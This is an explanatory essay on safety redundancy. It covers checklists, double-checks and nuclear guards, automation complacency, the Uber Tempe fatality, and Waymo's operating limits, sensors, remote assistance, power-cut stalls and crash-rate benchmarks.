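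At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, the odds of death after the checklist's introduction were 77% lower than before for patients whose teams completed it, and 57% higher for patients whose teams skipped it. Much of this difference probably comes from which patients were in each group rather than from whether teams completed the checklist, because teams skip checklists most often in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

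Urbach and colleagues objected that critics blamed poor implementation instead of considering that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies suggested. The Norwegian trial, published soon afterwards, is evidence that a checklist can prevent complications when staff introduce it carefully. Ontario's results are better evidence of what happens when a government simply requires one. Ontario did not require formal team training, and its reporting rule rewarded hospitals for ticking the boxes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, likewise found that results varied from hospital to hospital.

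### Two nurses, one answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* that there is still not enough evidence that this prevents errors. They cite an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only how often nurses double-checked.

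The checks may have little effect because they are rarely independent. Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses carried out more than 90% of the double checks the rules required, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the second nurse already knew the first one's answer. When nurses completed a required double check, the dose was not significantly less likely to contain an error than when they skipped the check or did only part of it.

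Nurses have understandable reasons for not doing each check from scratch. Zhao and colleagues list interruptions, time pressure, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also think the check is pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, quotes a nurse saying of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An unchanged dose usually is still right, which is why nurses keep relying on earlier checks. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with deliberate errors, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

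A second check takes time that another nurse could spend on other patients. Hospitals would probably be safer with a few truly independent checks on the most dangerous drugs than with a second signature on every dose. Zhao and colleagues also recommend requiring second checks mainly in higher-risk situations and giving nurses the staff and space to do them.

### When more guards mean less security

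After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials wanted to put more guards around nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

Redundancy can fail through common-cause failure, which Sagan calls common-mode error. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and a guard who knows the alarms and routines can disable the protection that the others provide. In a passage included in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan compared this with adding an engine to an aircraft. The extra engine is a useful backup, but it could explode and destroy the others.

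Adding people to check the same thing can also lead to shirking. A guard may watch less closely when several colleagues are watching the same fence. The design researcher Don Norman suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) notes that the mistake had passed reviews by more than 100 people. Each reviewer may have relied on the others, or they may have missed it because they all worked from the same drawings.

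Sagan's remaining reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. The booster joint that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had two rubber seals (O-rings). The night before the launch, managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their objections to launching in the cold after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both seals. Other researchers put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's habit of accepting small deviations as normal, and these explanations are compatible.

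How much harm shirking does depends on how strong it is. Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, showed this by varying Sagan's assumptions. Suppose that a guard working alone has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and that one successful guard is enough. If each of *n* guards succeeds with probability *e*, the chance that at least one does is

*1 − (1 − e)ⁿ*

The table shows the result if each additional guard lowers everyone's *e* by 15 percentage points, as Sagan assumed, or multiplies it by 0.85 or 0.95, as Bunn tried instead.

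| Guards | *e* falls by 15 points | *e* is multiplied by 0.85 | *e* is multiplied by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, security peaks at two guards and falls to zero at six. Under Bunn's milder assumptions, it rises to more than 90% and stays there for every number of guards shown. Bunn finds the milder assumptions more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently think that six guards provide some protection.

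Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. It could also have enough people for a two-person rule against traitors. But Bunn adds dangers that Sagan left out, because a site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its guards, train them less or skimp on background checks.

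*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a site whose managers keep hiring guards until they feel secure. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Traitors made the policy backfire when managers hired more guards than they could supervise. Shirking mostly wasted money and made the problem of traitors worse. Overcompensation did not make the policy backfire on its own, but it left the site with less margin if something else went wrong.

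These results depend on invented numbers. In the equations of an earlier version, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that once a site has 20% more guards than it needs, each is only 70% as effective. The whole force is then 16% weaker than before the extra hiring, and it recovers only when the site has about 75% more guards than it needs. Shirking did not backfire in the long run because the simulated managers kept hiring past that point, which a real manager might not be able to afford. When the simulated managers also expanded supervision, security reached the desired level.

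Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that the pitfalls of redundancy have been overemphasised. Nobody has published the measurements needed to tell whether this is true, at least for guards. Sagan's argument is a good reason to test a larger guard force before relying on it, but not to keep the force small.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Guards, nurses and surgeons check one another, but in an automated system people often have to check a machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

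Bainbridge pointed out that people are badly suited to supervising automated systems. Even motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom control the process by hand also lose their skill, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual and the task is hardest. Because operators get less practice the better the automation works, Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training.

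Experiments support the point about attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program watched the engines. The program sometimes missed an engine fault. Volunteers caught about 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When the engines were their only task, they caught nearly all of them. So complacency seems to come partly from a reasonable decision to spend attention where it is most needed. People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching cluttered pictures for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in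 100 did.

Pilots who fly with automation lose some skills more than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed, skills they need to notice that the automation is wrong.

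Similar effects may appear in medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system to highlight growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall.

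### One person in the car at Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving program. An employee sat at the wheel to take over if the program made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report.

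The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. The program classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

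The program determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard. The delay was meant to give the program time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. If the car had braked immediately at the program's limit of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at very roughly 15 to 20 mph instead of 39 mph.

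The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Several other layers could have saved Herzberg, but Uber had removed some of them and others were weak.

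| Layer | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Uber's driving program | Detected Herzberg but did not predict her path |
| Uber's emergency braking | Waited one second, and was not designed to brake hard if it could no longer prevent the collision |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Uber switched it off whenever its own program was driving |
| Operator | Was watching a phone |
| Second operator | Uber had removed this position about five months earlier |
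| Supervision of operators | A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the videos |
| Company safety management | Uber's test division had no safety manager or formal safety plan |
| State oversight | Arizona did little to supervise such tests |
| Road | A brick path on the median looked like a place to cross, although signs forbade it |

Volvo's system might well have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched the system off because its own radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and because the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. But after the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.

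The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and recorded how the program behaved. After removing that position, Uber gave the recording task to the person at the wheel, who then had a legitimate reason to look away from the road. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it awkward to watch television. Sagan's shirking could have weakened that check, because each operator can rely on the other. But these two operators could see each other working, unlike people who only know that someone else is there as a backup, and removing one probably did not make the car safer.

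The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, but a company that asks people to watch a machine that usually works for hours should expect some of them to stop watching, and Uber could have used its camera to discover this weeks before the crash.

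After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, monitored operators in real time and removed the one-second delay.

### Can an organisation keep its procedures alive?

Researchers who began working together at Berkeley in the 1980s think organisations can prevent this kind of decay. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe American aircraft carriers, where jets take off and land on a crowded deck and many of the crew are new each year. The crew train constantly, and several people listen to the same radio channels and correct one another. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations if they see a danger.

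They also reward people for reporting their own mistakes. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe a sailor who reported losing a tool on a carrier's deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day praised the sailor at a ceremony. American civilian pilots can report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days and usually avoid a penalty.

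Reports help only if someone acts on them. Five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber's self-driving division, warned executives by email that its test cars were often in accidents, partly because of poor behaviour by operators.

The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records, so they could not show which habits mattered. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) is a better test because it compares 74 American veterans' hospitals whose surgical teams had been trained in crew resource management with 34 that had not yet had the training. Teams learned how to challenge one another and how to hold briefings with a checklist. The yearly death rate fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and by 7% at the others.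 But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, 17 deaths per 1,000 patients against 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the larger improvement may be an unusually high rate returning to normal. Hospitals that had trained for longer did improve more, which suggests that at least part of the effect is real.

This kind of training costs far more than a printed checklist, because surgeons and nurses must leave work to attend, and new staff need it too. Managers also need a way to check whether it still works, since paperwork can show near-perfect compliance when the practice is poor. Bunn recommends learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a nuclear site and the guards respond with harmless laser weapons. The guards know they are being tested, so they are probably more alert than usual. Airports avoid this problem by inserting false images of weapons into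 the X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage. The screeners do not know when one will appear, so managers can measure how many they miss. The false images also appear often enough to keep screeners looking for threats.

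## What protects a driverless taxi besides its driving software?

Unlike Uber's test car in Tempe, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so the company that runs it needs other safeguards. Suppose someone in San Francisco orders a Waymo taxi to the airport on a wet evening.

### Where the car may drive

One safeguard is that the app accepts only trips within the service area. That area is part of the car's operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it to handle. In California, the company proposes the domain and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the limits that the DMV approved in November 2025.

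| Condition | Waymo's approved domain in California |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Time | Day and night |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

These limits are so wide that much of the protection comes from narrower limits that Waymo sets itself and can change at any time. For example, it can keep its cars away from a parade or off certain roads in bad weather. In May 2026 it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather, after some of its cars had driven into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

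A developer who defines a domain has to show that the car drives safely inside it, and that the car can detect when it is no longer inside and reach a safe state. Otherwise, the developer would have to show that the car is safe everywhere, including in conditions nobody has thought of.

This narrower claim is easier to test, though still not easy. The California DMV requires most companies to drive 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain, with a test driver, before applying to deploy their cars. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, an ordinary driver would have about 0.1 crashes over that distance. Completing it without a crash is better evidence that the car can handle the kinds of road it will use than that it crashes less often than people do, for which it is almost no evidence.

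### Detecting the edge of the domain

Some limits of the domain are easy to detect. The car can compare its position with a map, and the company can suspend service when forecasters expect snow. Others appear without warning, such as a flooded underpass or a lane closed an hour ago. The car has to recognise these with the same sensors and software it uses to drive, so they still need to be good even when the domain is restricted.

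Suppose that a car reaches the edge of its domain once in 10,000 miles, and that one in ten missed edges causes an injury. If the car misses 10% of the edges, these misses alone cause one injury per million miles, which is worse than the human average of about one per 1.3 million. If it misses 1%, they cause one per 10 million miles. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a car can drive very well inside its domain and still be dangerous because it fails to detect the edge.

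Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to detect closed freeway lanes. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents involving closed construction zones on freeways around Phoenix and San Francisco. The cars drove past signs saying the ramp was closed. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that Waymo then kept its cars off highways until it could update their software.

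Waymo resumed freeway rides in July, but the problem recurred. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101 south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. The California DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from every freeway in the state, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its cities (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo has since recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over how they handle closed lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

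Waymo's approved domain had included freeways at any speed, so it did not clearly exclude a closed lane. The ban on freeway driving immediately removes the hazard to freeway workers, since the car only has to identify which road it is on. But it makes many trips longer and moves the cars, including taxis to the airport, onto streets with more pedestrians and junctions.

### Maps and overlapping sensors

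Waymo's cars carry detailed three-dimensional maps, which record features such as bus lanes and railway crossings. Before its cameras can see a crossing, a car can therefore plan not to stop on the rails. The map serves a similar purpose to the codes on the floor of Amazon's warehouses. Amazon controls its floor, but a road crew can change a street without telling Waymo. The first car to encounter an unplanned closure has to detect it without help from the map, and Waymo can then quickly route the others around it.

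For that it uses three main kinds of sensor. Cameras see colours, signs and traffic lights, but software has to work out distances from the pictures. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes:

*distance = speed of light × echo time ÷ 2*

A lidar echo that arrives after 200 billionths of a second comes from an object 30 metres away. Lidar works in the dark, but dense fog or heavy rain can scatter its light. Radar's radio waves pass through fog more easily, and radar measures speed directly, but its picture is coarser.

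Waymo (2024) describes a system of 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views of up to 500 metres, plus microphones that can pick up sirens. Electrek reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, so Waymo evidently concluded that far fewer sensors would overlap enough. This fits the general pattern that adding a different kind of part can still help when more copies of the same part would add little.

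### Are cameras enough?

Tesla disagrees with Waymo about the need for different kinds of sensor. It stopped fitting radar to its mass-market cars in 2021, and its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, use cameras but no lidar.

Tesla's case against adding lidar and radar is partly about cost. Sensors that add $1,000 to each car would cost $1 billion per million cars sold. Tesla also points out that people drive mainly by sight, on roads built for human eyes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in August 2025 that adding lidar and radar makes a car less safe because the software has to choose which reading to use when the sensors' readings conflict.

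Sensors sometimes conflict. In 2021, Tesla's head of AI at the time, Andrej Karpathy, showed cases where the company's radar had made cars slow down needlessly near bridges, while the cameras alone handled the same scenes correctly. But that radar was inexpensive and had low resolution, and some conflicts are easy to remove, like the one between Uber's and Volvo's radars in Tempe.

Waymo argues that each kind of sensor covers weaknesses in the others. Waymo (2026) says its short-range lidars provide "redundant coverage to our cameras" by attaching accurate distances to the camera images. When two sensors differ, the software can combine their data rather than choose one, giving more weight to radar in fog, for instance, or to cameras when it reads a sign.

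American regulators opened an investigation in 2024 after four crashes in which Teslas were using the company's driver-assistance software in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The crashes are evidence against relying on cameras alone, because a second camera would probably have had the same trouble as the first in those conditions. They do not establish how Tesla's robotaxis perform, since these were private cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road.

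The most useful test would run the same software on the same drives with and without lidar, but neither company has published one. Comparing the two fleets' crash rates cannot isolate lidar's effect, because the fleets also differ in their maps, software, cities and operating rules.

The cost argument against lidar and radar is weaker for taxis than for private cars. If the sensors add $5,000 to a taxi that drives 300,000 miles, they cost less than two cents a mile. Lidar has also become much cheaper as carmakers have started fitting it to ordinary cars. A driverless taxi has nobody to notice what the cameras miss, so adding other kinds of sensor is probably worth the price.

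### Backup brakes, steering and computers

In an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel or press the brake pedal harder if the power steering or brake assistance fails. A driverless taxi needs backup steering and braking hardware instead.

Waymo's 2021 safety report describes a second computer that runs constantly and can bring the car to a stop if the main one fails. Either of two braking systems can stop the car. The steering has two motor controllers with separate power supplies, and the critical driving systems have independent power sources. Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, designed its taxi from scratch without a steering wheel and gave it two motors, two batteries and steering on both axles.

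These backups can be simple because they only have to work until the car stops. Suppose a backup braking system fails on average once in 10,000 hours. The chance that it fails during a 30-second stop is about one in 1.2 million. It is much more likely to have failed earlier without anyone noticing. If the car tests the backup once every 20 hours, an average of ten hours will have passed since the last test when the car needs it, so the chance that it is already broken is about one in 1,000. Testing the backup more often would therefore improve safety more than making it less likely to fail during the stop.

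Both braking systems also depend on the same four tyres, so ice can make both useless at once. The weather limit in the operational design domain protects the car from this common-cause failure, which no extra brake could prevent.

### Where the car can stop

If something goes wrong during a trip, the taxi tries to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition. California defines this as a low-risk state that a vehicle enters when its automated system fails or a human driver does not take over as requested. In practice, the taxi usually stops. According to Waymo's advice letter, the car chooses where to stop using its map and what it detects at the time, such as free space at the kerb, taking into account the passenger's safety, other road users, parking laws and the effect on traffic.

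Stopping at the kerb of a quiet street is usually safe, but stopping in a freeway lane may not be. An approaching driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop from 65 mph, compared with about 26 metres from 25 mph. The taxi can also stop somewhere safe for its passenger but dangerous for others, such as in front of a fire station.

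Moving to a safer stopping place can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been reasonable after many other collisions, but the taxi could not select the right fallback because it had not detected that a person was underneath it.

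Passengers may also need to leave a place quickly, for instance because someone is attacking the car. Waymo lets them call for help through a screen or the app. But a taxi that has stopped because it detects people around it may be unable to drive away, as a human driver could.

### Staff who advise the car

When a driverless taxi cannot resolve a situation, it can use remote assistance, which is advice from staff elsewhere. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane and the taxi cannot determine whether to wait, a staff member looks through its cameras and might suggest a path around the van. The taxi checks the suggestion against its own sensors and can reject it, or wait for a cyclist to pass before following it.

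In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer told a US Senate committee that some of the company's remote helpers work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Senator Edward Markey had written to seven companies the day before, and their replies describe different powers for their remote helpers.

| Company | Where its remote staff work | What they can do |
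|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Give advice and suggest paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene and suggest paths |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another |
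| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information and advice |

Waymo said in its letter that about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or one person for at least 43 cars. About half of the staff are in the Philippines. Only specially trained staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events, and only they can use the 2 mph tool, which moves a car from a fast lane onto the shoulder. Waymo had never used the tool outside training, but by providing it the company acknowledges that a car may sometimes stop where it should not stay.

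Remote staff cannot prevent an imminent collision, because they take several seconds to answer a car's request for help. The car must also stay safe if nobody answers. Aurora (2026) requires its trucks to be able to pull off the freeway on their own in that case, and Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a request.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the companies on several points. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a local driving licence, but not an American one. Messages between them and the cars take a median of 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 from the American centres. The difference probably matters little for a stationary car that waits several seconds for advice, but it would matter more for remote driving. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300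 milliseconds. Tesla did not disclose its delays.

A more serious criticism is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo replied that the rate per mile has fallen and that its cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. These percentages show that the mix of requests changed, but not whether the total did. Without knowing how often the cars request help, outsiders cannot determine how much they depend on staff or how many staff they need.

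Remote staff can also give a car wrong advice. Markey's report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject unsafe advice. A car can do this if, for example, its sensors detect a cyclist in the suggested path, but it has little basis for rejecting the advice if it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

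When advice is not enough, Waymo sends a roadside crew or a tow truck to recover the car. Police officers can call the company using a code on the window, and its staff can unlock manual controls so an officer can drive the car away.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars sometimes also asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

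The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises companies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual number, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

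Remote assistance had worked as a backup when cars ran into difficulties separately. The power cut was a common-cause failure because it gave hundreds of cars the same difficulty at the same time. Waymo does not publish its request rates, so this example uses invented figures. If 70 staff each take 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each making one request an hour, would send only 50 a minute, so the staff could easily keep up.

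Suppose a power cut makes 800 of these cars each send a new request after every three minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, about 300 requests would arrive each minute, twice as many as the staff can handle. A queue builds up until each car waits about four and a half minutes for every three minutes it drives. At any moment, about 60% of the cars are standing still, although none has broken down.

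In the real power cut, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. According to the filing, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, so fewer than 64 needed a person to retrieve the car. Waymo says not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and some were due to ordinary congestion.

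The power cut also weakened other safeguards. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Its four remote assistance centres protect it if one of them fails, but not if demand exceeds what their combined staff can handle. Stopped cars also got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that staff may have to free some cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case.

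It is unclear how much harm the stalled cars did. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said they had blocked some emergency vehicles and asked Waymo's chief executive to remove them, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative later acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed first responders. The company's filing mentions two cars that first responders moved by hand. None of these accounts reports how long any ambulance or fire engine was delayed.

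Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Its staff can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. In the invented example, the staff could keep up if the 800 cars made requests a third as often. Zoox instead monitors how busy its remote staff are and can withdraw taxis from service, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. This may be the more general solution, because it does not depend on anyone having foreseen the cause of the overload.

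An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, mobile networks, depots and roads at the same time. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo told the utilities commission that the San Francisco power cut raised no safety issue that the commission's new rules needed to address.

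When Waymo applied to expand to more of California, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the power cut. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo for more information about how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and approved the application in August 2026. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), they ruled that the agency's objection was outside their authority because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The DMV had approved the larger area on November 21, 2025, a month before the power cut.

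## What does the crash and recall record of driverless taxis show?

Injuries are a more direct measure of safety than stalled cars, which are a nuisance and sometimes a danger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes the taxis' crash rates beside a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

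| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo counts every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault. The first row represents about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%.

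Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that nobody dies and that the driving program never changes.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its taxis operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison. It then adjusts the result in two ways.

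Waymo's first adjustment raises the human injury-crash rate, because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the rates for serious-injury and airbag crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported.

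The other adjustment is for location. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with one crash per million miles would then have a crash rate 79% lower than the human benchmark, rather than 64% lower.

How much safer Waymo's cars seem than people depends on the benchmark. The difference would seem small against Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. But that figure includes freeways and rural roads and omits unreported injuries. Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the right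 one to compare with a taxi fleet's, since the fleet's crashes are usually with cars outside it.

Differences between cities in Waymo's crash reduction also come largely from the human benchmark. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is therefore 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix.

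Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, and taxis probably do more of their driving then than private cars do, so this adjustment would probably make the reduction larger. A driverless taxi also has no driver to injure and often no passengers. That lowers its injury rate without making its driving any safer, but it cannot explain most of the difference. Crashes that inflate an airbag are also 82% less frequent, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

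### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion from older data. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

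Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Until 2025 they had to report even trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. IIHS removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. This left 736 crashes across all companies, and IIHS judged that people would have reported only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those reportable crashes. With that number, chance alone leaves a plausible range of about 59% to 75% for the reduction, and different judgements about what people report could widen it.

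| City | Police-reportable crashes per mile, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% |
| Los Angeles | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% |
| Austin (small sample) | +4% |

The IIHS figure of 35% for San Francisco is far below the 90% that Waymo reports there for injury crashes. The studies cover different years, and IIHS includes crashes that only damaged property, which Waymo's cars avoid less often than injury crashes. Waymo's adjustment for location may explain some of the remaining gap. San Francisco's benchmark deserves more scrutiny than the others because the city accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles and more than half of the predicted injury crashes.

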